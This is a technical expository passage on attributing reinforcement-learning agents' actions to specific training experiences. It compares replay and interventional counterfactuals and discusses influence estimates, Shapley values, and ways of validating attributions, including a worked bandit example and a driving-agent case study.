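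A record's return score also depends on the other records in the training data. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, removing all the negatively scored records reduced the number of training rounds by an average of 9 per cent, while removing only the worst eighth of them reduced it by 28 per cent. Hu and colleagues think this is probably because the influences of separate records don't simply add up. A record with a slightly negative score may still be useful once others are removed.

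The most harmful records often had misleading advantages. In FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes, some moves away from the goal had positive advantages and some moves towards it had negative ones. A faithful explanation might therefore have to present a sensible move to a user as one the agent learned to avoid. Hu and colleagues say that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because effects are hard to trace through data that the agent collects for itself.

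### Single experiences in a replay buffer

Other agents keep their experiences in a replay buffer and return to them throughout training. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, changed the training of such agents so that a rough leave-one-out comparison is available at any time. Each experience gets its own random mask, which switches off about half of the network. The agent uses only the other half when it trains on that experience. To estimate the experience's influence, the researchers flip the mask, so that only the half that did not train on it is active:

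influence ≈ L(half that did not train on the experience) − L(whole network).

L can be any performance measure, such as the return. A developer could explain a single action by setting L to the probability of that action instead, but Hiraoka and colleagues applied the method to overall performance.

They tested its accuracy on four simulated robots. If the masks work, the half that trained on an experience should fit it better than the half that didn't, which would happen by chance for 50 per cent of experiences. For the part of the agent that estimates future reward, this held for more than 90 per cent of experiences in every task. For the policy, it held for more than 70 per cent for the one-legged Hopper, more than 80 per cent for Walker2d and Ant, and more than 90 per cent for Humanoid.

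This test is fairly easy because it checks only the sign of an experience's influence on itself. A correct sign doesn't show that the experience influenced an action in a different situation, which an explanation requires, or that it did so more than other experiences, which an explanation usually requires too. Hiraoka and colleagues did, however, use the estimates to identify experiences that harmed underperforming agents, and deleting the influence of those experiences significantly improved the agents' performance.

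Retraining a Humanoid agent once for each of its experiences would take about 462 days, as projected from the time for one training step. Training with the masks took a little over a day and a half. However, a developer has to use the masks from the start of training and can't apply them to an agent already trained without them.

The separation between the halves is also incomplete. The theoretical argument that an experience leaves the other half unaffected assumes that the experience dominates the half it trains, but each half learns from a great many experiences. The other half also trains on data the agent collected after learning from that experience, so the experience may have shaped both halves.

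The output is a single step and a number. For Humanoid, a user would see a robot in one posture, the forces at its joints, a reward and the next posture. She might understand a fall, but probably not a small adjustment of the hip. The number has no everyday meaning either, so a tool could use it only to rank experiences or to show whether one helped or harmed.

### Following one record across rounds

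Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate what one record does over several rounds of PPO. They define the effect they want as the change in f when a record drops out of one training step and the rest of training takes its course, including any changes in the data the agent collects. Writing Δ for the resulting shift in the weights, they approximate this removal effect as

∇f(θ_T) · Δ_T,

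where T marks the end of training. The shift begins as (η/b)∇ℓ(z), which undoes the record's share of a training step with b records. Each training step in a later round then updates it:

new Δ = (I − ηH) × old Δ + B × Δ at the start of the round.

The bracket is the same as in the formula by Wang and colleagues and carries the shift through later training. An agent with slightly different weights at the start of a round would meet slightly different situations, and B, which is new, estimates how training on these would move the weights further. B does not apply within the record's own round, because the agent has already collected that round's data.

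Measuring a record's effect over more rounds of training can reverse its score. In LunarLander, Liu and colleagues found that some steps that helped to stabilise the craft seemed harmful when they considered only the next update, but proved beneficial over more rounds. Single-round scores also tended to overrate steps from late in an episode. An explanation based on these scores might show the user the last moments of a landing and leave out the earlier manoeuvre that made it possible.

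Liu and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining, and included gradient tracing in the comparison. For two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, they removed 100 random groups of 4,096 records, retrained 32 times for each group and checked whether the summed scores ranked the groups correctly. In FrozenLake they estimated the effects of removing single records from 256 retraining runs. In all three cases the agent collected its later data anew. The correlations with the measured effects were as follows, with 1 meaning perfect agreement:

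| Task | What they removed | Gradient tracing | RL-IF without B | RL-IF with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Groups | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah | Groups | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| FrozenLake | Single records | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

RL-IF did better than gradient tracing on the robots, but its correlation of about 0.2 is low. It may be enough to pick out harmful data in bulk. When Liu and colleagues filtered training data with the version without B, agents needed on average 43 per cent fewer rollouts to match standard training. But a correlation this low isn't enough to tell a user confidently that one particular step made the difference. Gradient tracing, on which Hu and colleagues based their scores, had almost no relation to the measured effects for Ant, even though the test covered only two rounds.

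In FrozenLake, the agreement was much better, and B clearly helped. The difference there between gradient tracing and RL-IF without B was well within the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also ran a simpler comparison in which the later data stayed the same. In that comparison, RL-IF agreed closely with retraining, and the agreement declined only slowly as they extended the period from one round to five. Gradient tracing agreed well for one round but not for longer periods.

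All these tests used a measure of return as f. The log-probability of a single action could also be used as f, but a good match for return doesn't guarantee one for an action, which may depend on a few unusual records.

Liu and colleagues justify removing records from the robots' training data in groups by noting that removing a single record often changes the final policy so little that the randomness of the environment hides the effect. This makes it harder for researchers to validate a score, and it is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to explain an action by pointing to one step.

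## Two counterfactuals: keeping later training data fixed or collecting it again

In a driving simulator, a car brakes and steers left where it could have driven straight on. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces this choice to training episode 435, in which driving straight on from the same situation had taken the car off the road. That experience changed the values the car uses to choose its actions. It also changed the later training data, because the car then drove differently, met different situations and learned from those as well. To ask how the car would act without that road departure, we have to decide whether to keep the later situations in the training log or replace them with the ones the car would have met instead.

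The two counterfactuals are the same for the Mario level designer that learned from recorded sessions, because other programs made the recordings and leaving one out doesn't alter the rest. They can differ for the later version, which keeps learning during use. If a penalty makes that agent stop adding Goombas, its user has no more Goombas to keep or delete, so the agent gets no further rewards or penalties for them.

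### Replay and intervention

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, by Amit Kiran Rege, defines both comparisons exactly. Both vary w, the weight with which the agent learns from one experience. At w = 1, training runs as it did, while at w = 0 the agent still has the experience but learns nothing from it, so a crash still ends the episode. The quantity to explain, such as the probability of braking after training, is f(w, h, c), where h is the training history up to and including the experience and c is everything the agent meets afterwards.

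The replay effect of removing the lesson keeps the later data as they were:

f(0, h, c) − f(1, h, c).

The interventional effect lets the altered agent collect its later data anew. Chance plays a part in what an agent meets, so the definition averages over all possible continuations:

Σ_c Q₀(c) f(0, h, c) − Σ_c Q₁(c) f(1, h, c).

Here Q_w(c) is the probability that an agent that learned from the experience with weight w later encounters c. Both definitions hold the history fixed up to the experience. Rege points out that fixing any more would turn the interventional effect into replay, and fixing less would average over histories in which this experience never happened.

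For small changes in w, one equation connects the two effects:

interventional effect = average replay effect + Σ_c Q̇(c) f(1, h, c).

The average is over the continuations that the unaltered agent could have met, and Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes as w rises. The sum on the right is the effect of the shift in later data, which replay leaves out. It is zero if later data don't depend on the agent, as with the offline agents that Deshmukh and colleagues studied, or if every continuation leads to the same f. It is large when an experience makes the agent more likely to meet continuations whose f is very different from that of the others.

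### A worked example with two levers

The shift can outweigh the replay effect and reverse its sign. Rege proves this with a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two levers, or arms, without knowing how often each pays. The agent consists of a single number p, its probability of picking arm 1. A reward of 1 changes p as follows:

logit(new p) = logit(p) + η/p, if arm 1 paid,

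logit(new p) = logit(p) − η/(1 − p), if arm 0 paid.

Here η is the step size, and the logit of p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number. Dividing by the probability of the choice gives more weight to rewards from rarely chosen arms. A reward of 0 causes no update.

Suppose the agent starts at p = 1/4, picks arm 1 and receives a reward. With a step size of (ln 3)/4, the update adds ln 3 to the logit and takes p to exactly 1/2. A second round follows with a step size of 2. Arm 1 always pays and arm 0 pays 95 per cent of the time. The quantity to explain is p after both rounds. An agent that had the same first round but learned nothing from it would enter the second round with p still at 1/4. The formulas give these results:

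| Second round | Probability with the lesson | Probability without it | Final p with the lesson | Final p without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.475 | 0.7125 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Arm 0 does not pay | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With the lesson, final p averages 0.512. The average replay effect of removing the lesson is calculated using the probabilities from the agent that had it and the final values from the agent that didn't. This gives an average of 0.516, a rise of about 0.004. If the agent without the lesson makes its own choice in the second round, the probabilities change too, and the average falls to 0.275, a drop of about 0.237.

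The equation for small changes in weight shows the same pattern with opposite signs, because it describes strengthening the lesson instead of removing it. Per unit of weight, the average replay effect is −0.012, the shift in later data contributes +0.258, and the interventional effect is +0.246.

The small negative number comes from the division by p. An agent that missed the lesson gives arm 1 a low probability, so a reward from arm 1 in the second round moves its logit by 8 instead of 4, past the logit of the agent that had the lesson. A reward from arm 0 also lowers its logit less. But the lesson doubled the chance that the agent would pick arm 1 in the second round, and the step is so large that whichever arm gives a reward in that round nearly determines the outcome. A user who asked why the agent now prefers arm 1 would learn from the replay effect that the early reward slightly discouraged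 the preference, and from the interventional effect that it was a major reason for it.

In his prose, Rege illustrates the reversal with a poor arm that gives no reward and so pushes the learner towards the better one. That example doesn't fit his update rule, under which a reward of 0 leaves p unchanged and both effects are zero. His proof uses a rewarded pull, as here.

The reversal also requires arm 0 to give a reward more than about 87 per cent of the time, if the other settings are unchanged. If arm 0 gives a reward half the time, strengthening the lesson has a positive effect under both counterfactuals, but the average replay effect is 0.054 and the interventional effect is 0.253. Replay then gets the direction right but underestimates the size by almost four fifths, which may be a more common error than reversal.

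### Why more replays don't help

Rege shows that better records are not always enough to close the gap, even if an engineer has every possible continuation of the training run, knows how probable each one was for the original agent, and can replay the altered agent through all of them at any weight.

His construction also has two rounds. After the first round, the agent's state is 0 if it learned normally and −1 if it learned nothing. In the second round, the environment returns 1 with probability σ(γ × state) and 0 otherwise, and the returned value becomes the agent's final state. Here σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2, and γ describes how the environment responds to the agent.

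Two environments, one with γ = 4 and the other with γ = −4, both return a 1 half the time for the original agent, whose state is 0. A replay keeps the second-round result and the final state fixed, so every replay effect is zero in both environments. If the altered agent, whose state is −1, goes through the second round itself, it gets a 1 with a probability of about 2 per cent in the first environment and 98 per cent in the second. Removing the lesson therefore lowers the expected final state by 0.48 in the first and raises it by 0.48 in the second. The engineer's records are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those records can give the correct effect for both.

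The missing information is how the environment would have responded to a different agent. Suppose the second round consists of a person's judgment of a design partner. The logs contain her reactions to the partner she had, but we can't tell from them whether she would have liked a bolder one more or less.

### When the logs are enough

An engineer can still work out the interventional effect from logged data if the agent influences its future only through its actions. Rege calls this the action-only class. Situations and rewards may depend on what has happened so far, including earlier actions, but the agent's weights may affect them only through its actions. The engineer must also know the learning rule and the probability with which any version of the agent takes each action. The original agent must have had some chance of taking any action the altered agent might take. The logged data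 must also be sufficient to evaluate f for the altered agent.

Under these conditions, she can weight each continuation by how much more or less likely the altered agent was to act that way:

weight of c = product over later rounds of (altered agent's probability of the action) / (original agent's probability of the action).

In the bandit, the altered agent picks arm 1 with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2. Continuations with arm 1 therefore get a weight of 0.5, and those with arm 0 get 1.5. Weighting the original probabilities in the table this way gives an average final p of 0.275, the same as letting the altered agent choose.

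Long training runs make this much harder. The method needs the whole distribution of continuations, but a single run supplies only one. The weights also multiply across actions. If the altered agent was 10 per cent more likely to take each of the next 100 actions, that continuation gets a weight of nearly 14,000, and a handful of such continuations would dominate any estimate. The method can't be used at all for an agent that always takes its top-scoring action, because the original agent has no chance of taking the action an altered agent would take if its top-scoring action were different.

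Some training set-ups also violate the main condition. The car that Irfan and colleagues trained moved on to the next stage of its curriculum once it reached the goal in at least 16 of 20 test drives. The next task therefore depends on the agent's current policy, not only on the actions in its training log. A human teacher who steps in when she loses confidence in a learner creates a similar dependence, and even she may not know her rule for stepping in. Rege proves that if such a dependence is unknown, logged data again fail to determine the interventional effect.

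Engineers with a simulator can avoid the problem by training the altered agent in it many times. They can't do this for a robot or design partner that learned from real people, because they can't rerun those interactions with the altered agent.

### Small steps and short windows

If each update changes the agent only slightly, the altered agent behaves much like the original and meets much the same data. Rege makes this precise for the bandit. Suppose p always stays between some margin m and 1 − m, and no step size exceeds m/(1 − m). With final p as the quantity to explain, the gap between the interventional effect and the average replay effect is then at most

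(rounds left) × (step size at the experience) × (sum of later step sizes) / 16m³.

The example satisfies these conditions, with m = 1/4, if the second step size is cut from 2 to 0.1. The average replay effect is then +0.245 and the interventional effect is +0.272. The gap of 0.027 is within the formula's limit of 0.110. The original step size was far outside the permitted range, since a single reward moved p from 0.5 to 0.98.

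The guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer, because the number of remaining rounds appears twice in the formula, once directly and once through the sum. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 rounds left, the formula allows a gap of up to 400, which is too large to constrain a quantity between 0 and 1. The real gap may still be small, but a low learning rate alone doesn't justify replay for an agent that trains for millions of steps.

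Liu and colleagues reach a more encouraging result for PPO. They assume that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the experience, and that the training error and the data can change only so sharply. Under these assumptions, the part of an experience's influence that passes through later data stays modest relative to the rest, and their upper bound on it grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their retraining tests on the two simulated robots are consistent with this, but two rounds leave little time for the data to diverge. They also caution that the effect through later data is not necessarily the smaller one everywhere.

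Some comparisons fall between full replay and full intervention. One can let the altered agent influence which experiences it gets for the next L rounds, then draw each later experience with the probabilities that the original agent would have given it. The altered agent keeps learning throughout. With L = 0 this gives the average replay effect, and with L equal to all the remaining rounds it gives the interventional effect. The error from stopping at L is exactly the sum of what the omitted rounds would have contributed. Each round's contribution depends on how much of the original change in the agent survives until then, how strongly that change affects the incoming data, and how much the final result depends on which data arrive. A short window may be enough if later training steadily shrinks the change, but if training amplifies it, the omitted rounds can matter more than the included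 ones.

On this basis, Rege treats methods that use only an agent's most recent data as approximations with small L, which are sound if the omitted part is small. But to check whether it is small, engineers have to know how strongly the environment responds to changes in the agent, and their logs may not contain that information.

### Where the existing methods stand

Methods for tracing an agent's behaviour to its training often seem to disagree when they are in fact measuring different things. Rege sorts them by the unit they remove or reweight, what happens to later data, and the quantity they explain. The table applies his scheme and adds the trajectory clusters, the driving agent, and a method for language models from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026). That method scores whole episodes in the latest PPO buffer and discards those with negative scores before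 the model trains on them.

| Method | Unit | Later data | Quantity explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One use of an example in one training step | As recorded, from a source that doesn't react to the model | Behaviour of the final model |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Cluster of trajectories | Remaining recordings, which don't react to the agent | Action in one situation |
| Irfan and colleagues | One or more logged mishaps | As recorded | Choice between two actions in one situation |
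| Hiraoka and colleagues | Stored experience | Rest of the replay buffer, unchanged | Performance of the agent |
| Hu and colleagues | Record in the latest buffer | Nothing beyond the current round | Action or return after that round |
| Shu and colleagues | Episode in the latest buffer | Nothing beyond the current round | Behaviour of the model soon afterwards |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record in one training step | Collected anew, with the effect estimated | Return of the final policy |
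| Rege | One experience at one point in training | Collected anew | Any measure of the final agent |

Rege lists an early workshop version of the method by Liu and colleagues among those that keep later data fixed. Their full paper has since changed the target to include the data the altered agent would collect. He also includes a method by Gottesman and colleagues that measures how much a recorded step changes a policy's estimated performance, which doesn't explain a trained agent's actions.

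Khadivpour and Guzdial's responsibility score, as a log of changes, estimates neither effect and so has no place in the table.

People who ask "why did it do that?" want to know about one action of one finished agent. The three teams in the table that explain single actions either keep later data fixed or look no further than one round. Liu and colleagues follow the agent into new data, but they tested their estimates on return, not on single actions. So none of these teams tested whether an agent that gathers its own data would have acted differently if it had missed a certain experience and then continued training.

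### Which one does "because" mean?

How non-experts actually understand the word is a matter for experiments. What follows are arguments about which effect would make the sentence true.

The case for the interventional effect starts with the question people naturally ask, which is whether the agent would still have acted as it did if an earlier event hadn't happened. They imagine the world continuing from that moment without the event. A replay instead takes a car that never learned from its road departure and gives it, for the rest of its training, the experiences of a car that did. The altered agent even learns from actions it would no longer have chosen. Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that their replays don't model how retraining would change the car's exploration or its teacher's interventions.

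Leaving the road departure in episode 435 out of the log led the car to prefer driving straight on. In real training, a car with that preference would probably have driven straight on there again, left the road and learned the same lesson a little later. The episode's replay effect on the final choice is decisive, but its interventional effect could be close to zero. Replay may overstate the importance of this episode, whereas it greatly understated the importance of the early reward in the bandit.

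But ordinary speech doesn't always follow the interventional effect either. People say that a child keeps away from the stove because she once burned her hand on it, even if she would have burned it eventually anyway, because that burn is the one that taught her. By the same reasoning, the car brakes because of episode 435, whatever other accidents it would have had later. Replay captures this by keeping the rest of the car's history as it was.

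Replay is also better for understanding one particular agent, because the interventional effect compares averages over many possible agents. In the lever example, the average of 0.275 describes hardly any of them, since most would end near 0.02 and a quarter near 1. The interventional effect also includes everything that followed from an experience. A random turn early in training might determine which half of a map an agent explores, and most of its later skills would then depend on that turn. The turn would be a true explanation, in a sense, of why the agent later opened a door, but it would not help the person asking.

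The better choice depends on what the person wants to do. Someone deciding whether to delete a bad session from a fixed set of recordings and retrain on the rest needs the replay effect. A designer whose partner learns from her as they work needs the interventional effect, because she wants to know what a penalty will lead to once the partner has adapted and begun to make different suggestions. The passenger in the braking car mainly wants to know what the car has learned about places like this one. For him, a past mishap is a fair answer even if another mishap would have taught the car the same thing, as long as he doesn't conclude that the car would be reckless without that particular one.

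An explanation can make its claim clear by stating the comparison in a few extra words. "With the same later training but without this mishap, the car would have driven straight on" describes a replay effect. "If the car had not learned from this mishap and had gone on practising, it would probably brake here anyway" describes an interventional one. Both sentences could be true of the same car, so a passenger given only a "because" would have to guess which was meant.

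## Testing an attribution by removing or editing experiences

The most direct way to test a training-history explanation is to remove the experience it names, retrain the agent and see whether the action changes. But a changed action is weak evidence without a comparison, because some agents, like the Seaquest agents that Deshmukh and colleagues trained, change most of their actions whichever experiences are removed.

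One control is to remove the same number of experiences at random. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses this control for image generators. The test removes the training images that a method identifies for a picture, generates the picture again and measures how similar it is to the original. Random removals lower the similarity by about 2 to 3 per cent, so removing the images a method identifies has to lower it by clearly more than that. The paper distinguishes how reliably a method beats random removal from how large the change is. An experience can have an effect in every test and still have too small an effect to explain the action.

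A stricter control is to remove the experiences that look most like the current situation. If this changes the action as often as removing the attributed experiences does, the attribution method adds nothing to a search for similar pictures. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect a difference. It reports that methods based on similarity often picked convincing examples but could not meaningfully predict how large networks would behave with different training data.

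### Scoring many attributions at once

Leave-one-out retraining, which omits a single experience, tests attributions one at a time. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score to test all of a method's attribution scores together. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, half of it, and train a model on each subset. They predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs, averaged over many test cases.

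Suppose a method gives four recorded drives, A to D, the scores 4, 2, −3 and 1 for their contribution to braking. Here are invented results for four subsets:

| Drives kept | Sum of scores | Measured score for braking |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.9 |
| A and D | 5 | 0.6 |
| B and C | −1 | 0.7 |
| C and D | −2 | 0.2 |

The method ranks the subsets correctly except that it swaps the middle two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Park and colleagues estimate that the score requires 100 to 500 models in practice. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and trained several models on each. Training this many models is easier to justify because the same models can be used to test many attribution methods and many outputs.

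A good score still doesn't validate a particular explanation. The score covers all the training examples, most of which a user never sees, and a method can rank random subsets well while naming the wrong example as the most important. *LoRIF*'s leave-one-out test has a similar limit, because it uses 50 examples chosen at random before any scores were computed. A developer who plans to show users the top-ranked example has to test examples selected by rank.

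### Replaying a driving agent's log exactly

The driving agent that Irfan and colleagues built in the CARLA simulator is simple enough for such a test to be exact. It has no neural network. Its policy is a table that lists a value for each of nine actions in every situation, and each action combines steering left, right or straight with throttle, coasting or braking. Seven coarse features, such as speed and position in the lane, define a situation. Every 0.2 seconds the car takes the action with the highest value. It learns the values by Q-learning:

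new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ = 0.98 slightly discounts later rewards. If the episode ends, the term with γ drops out. The step size α is n^−0.6 for the n-th update of a value, so later updates change that value less.

The researchers logged every update, so they can reproduce the trained car exactly by starting from the same table and applying the same updates in the same order. They can also leave out or edit an update and calculate exactly what changes. Because the later data stay fixed, this change is the replay effect.

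They did this with what they call bad experiences, meaning driving steps on which something went wrong. Leaving the road costs 100 points and ends the episode. Minor hazards, such as touching the edge of the lane, cost 1 point each. FULL is the car as trained. SKIP leaves out the bad experiences, and NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties. The car trained in six stages, ending with a 232-metre loop that has four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal:

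| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the full task, both edited cars failed every time, so the bad experiences mattered there. In three of the other stages, they made almost no difference. The edits for the full task affected about 22 per cent of the logged updates, and Irfan and colleagues did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the amount of editing rather than from what the experiences contained.

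In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than removing the whole experiences. If an accident stays in the training data without its penalty, the car still earns points for the distance it covered on that step, so it may come to prefer the action. Removing the whole accident isn't neutral either, because the action keeps whatever value it had before. In a small test world with a cliff, the trained agent valued stepping towards the edge at −109.17. When its falls were left out of training, that value stayed at the initial 0.00, and the agent kept going over the cliff until time ran out. The result of the comparison therefore depends partly on the starting values, which an explanation would not normally mention.

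### Episode 435

To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues looked at test drives in which FULL reached the goal but an edited car failed. From the failing car's final ten decisions, they picked the last one where FULL would have acted differently, and asked why FULL preferred its own action to the failing car's. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change FULL's choice if either the experiences or their penalties were removed.

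In the situation from episode 435, FULL steers left and brakes, while SKIP drives straight on with throttle and soon leaves the road. FULL's own accident there had lowered its value for driving straight on from 41.65 to 32.53. The drop is modest for a penalty of 100 because the step size was already small. By the update rule, this was roughly the 95th update of that value. Here is how the accident affects the final choice:

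| Training log | Value of left and brake minus value of straight and throttle | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 | Left and brake |
| Accident kept, penalty removed | 0.48 | Left and brake |
| Accident left out | −1.49 | Straight and throttle |

The accident shifts the balance by 7.63 points. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of these, and the other 1.97 come from the ordinary reward for that step and from the end of the episode, which cut off any further reward. Removing the penalty alone would not change the decision, even though it accounts for about three quarters of the shift. So the explanation "the car brakes here because it lost points for leaving the road" fails the test, although "the car brakes here because it once left the road" passes. A passenger would probably not notice the difference.

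### How much the 47 decisions prove

For each of 47 distinct decisions, the search found a group of experiences that changed FULL's choice. A single experience was enough for 25 of them. In 46 cases, FULL switched to the failing car's action. In 29 of those 46, the group consisted of earlier attempts at that action in the same situation, all of which had ended badly. In another 15, things had gone wrong in the situation that action leads to.

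These numbers need careful reading because the search looked for groups that change the choice. The small size of the groups is more informative, as is FULL's switch to the predicted action out of eight alternatives. However, the edited car had already chosen that action, so the prediction was not blind.

The random control, which removed the same number of other bad experiences, never changed the choice. This was an easy test to pass because the agent's values are stored in a table, where an experience from another situation usually has little effect on the values in question. A harder control removed unpenalised experiences of the alternative action in the same situation. Such experiences existed for 26 decisions, and removing them changed the choice in 6. For those 6, an explanation that names only an accident leaves out uneventful drives that the choice also depended on.

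Many of the car's choices in the full task were also near ties. The median gap between the two highest values was 0.009 points, equivalent to about nine millimetres of driving, since the car earns one point per metre of progress. Small edits can easily reverse such a choice. In five of the 47 decisions, the car had never updated the value of the action it chose, and four were exact ties, which the car broke using a fixed order of actions. It is hard to say the car learned to prefer those actions.

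Most of the explained situations were also ones that the edited cars had got into. FULL passed through the explained situation in only 38 of 140 cases. To test whether the experiences mattered for driving, the researchers let an edited car drive up to the decision and then handed control to FULL. FULL reached the goal in three of nine valid cases, while the version without the explaining experiences failed in all nine. In the other six cases, the handover came too late for FULL to recover. The difference is in the expected direction but comes from only three drives.

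Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, so a second car trained the same way might rely on quite different experiences. They also did not show the explanations to users, so the study provides evidence that the explanations are faithful within the log, but not that they are useful.

### When either of two experiences would do

Single experiences can hide each other's effect in a removal test, just as two clusters of lava accidents can. Suppose a car had two accidents at the same junction, and either would have been enough to make it brake there. Write v for the result of training, with 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it doesn't. Then v is 0 without either accident and 1 with one or both. The leave-one-out effect of the first accident is

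v(both) − v(second only) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The second accident also gets zero.

The Shapley value, which *Data Shapley* (2019) brought from game theory to training data, avoids this result. It adds the experiences to the training data one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes when it joins. With two accidents there are two orders. If the first accident joins first, it changes v from 0 to 1. If it joins second, the car already brakes and nothing changes. Its Shapley value is therefore

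½ × [v(first only) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(second only)] = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The second accident also gets one half, so together they account for the whole effect. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves more generally that each of m interchangeable examples gets 1/m of the group's value, although its leave-one-out effect is zero.

Ranking experiences by their leave-one-out effects can distort what a user sees. In a small classification example in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), most training points belong to clusters of similar points, and only the one point with no neighbours has a leave-one-out effect above zero. A tool that ranked a car's experiences this way might leave out twenty similar accidents and show the user one unusual event.

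A Shapley value has its own ambiguity, however. Suppose instead that the car brakes only if it had both accidents:

| | Either accident is enough | Both accidents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, but a person who asks what would have happened without the first accident should get opposite answers for the two columns. A Shapley value of one half is a share of the credit and doesn't predict the result of removing anything.

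Duplicates can also change how an explanation ranks experiences. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that a seller could copy someone else's dataset and claim half its value. Similarly, if a log stores an accident worth 0.6 twice, each copy gets 0.3 and falls below a less important experience worth 0.4.

Computing exact Shapley values also requires a training run for every subset of the experiences, so researchers group the experiences or train on only some subsets and estimate the rest.

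*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows that redundancy can also make the linear datamodeling score fail. Suppose a model succeeds only if its training data include group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Each group has a Shapley value of ¼, so the prediction for any pair is their sum, ½. But four of the six possible pairs succeed and two fail. Because the predictions are all the same, their rank correlation with the outcomes is undefined, even though every Shapley value is exactly right.

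Experiments by Heidari and colleagues show how much information can be lost by giving each group of training data a single score. They trained networks on combinations of eight groups of arithmetic data and fitted several models to predict the results. One model, which accounted for how groups combine, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured results. When they reduced the same model to one score per group and added the scores, the correlation fell to 0.39. In another experiment, they split one kind of data into two halves. Each half made the other more useful around the time the network learned the task, but the two were redundant by the end of training.

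When experiences are redundant, a faithful explanation has to include the whole group, for example "either of these two accidents would have been enough". Irfan and colleagues could find some of these groups because they removed similar bad experiences together. Removing experiences only one at a time would miss them.

### Retraining with a different seed

The random seed complicates a removal test too. If an engineer removes an accident from the training data, retrains with a new seed and finds that the car no longer brakes, either the removal or the new seed could have caused the change.

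Averaging over many seeds separates the effect of removing an experience from random variation between runs, but it can miss changes in that variation. In one small regression task in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Similarly, cars trained with a certain accident in the data might all brake gently, while without it, half might brake hard and half not at all. The average braking force could be the same, even though removing the accident changed how every car brakes.

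The same paper disputes the conclusion that attribution methods can't predict leave-one-out results. It calls leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy" because removing one example from a large dataset changes the range of possible models only slightly, and detecting the change takes many runs.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much this noise lowers a method's score. If researchers train R models on each subset and average them, then for ordinary correlation

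expected score = noise-free score / √(1 + λ/R).

Here λ is the ratio of the variance due to the seed to the variance due to the choice of data. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with five. For a language model that Vary and colleagues tested on a question-answering task, λ was 0.19, and a perfect method would score 0.98 with five models per subset. A low score that can indicate a poor method for the language model could therefore be due to noise alone for the image classifier.

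Pairing the runs removes some of the noise. In *LoRIF*, each run without an example starts from the same weights as a full run and uses the same batches, except that the batch containing the example shrinks from eight examples to seven. But small changes early in training can grow, so an engineer who tests a single agent this way should also remove a few random experiences to see how easily the agent's action changes.

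### What influence functions predict instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer another reason why estimates and retraining disagree. They trained several networks to read handwritten digits, removed one random training example at a time and repeated this 20 times. The table shows how well influence functions agreed with three ways of measuring the effect on test error, with 1 meaning perfect correlation:

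| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence functions were nearly useless for predicting the result of retraining, but they came close to the quantity in the last column. The proximal Bregman response function finds the weights θ that minimise

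(average change in predictions) − (1/N) × (error on the removed example) + (λ/2) × |θ − θ_s|².

N is the number of training examples, θ_s is the finished model's weights, and λ here sets how strongly the formula discourages changes to those weights. The first term uses a measure called the Bregman divergence to discourage changes in the model's predictions on the training data. In effect, the formula makes the finished model do worse on one example while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible.

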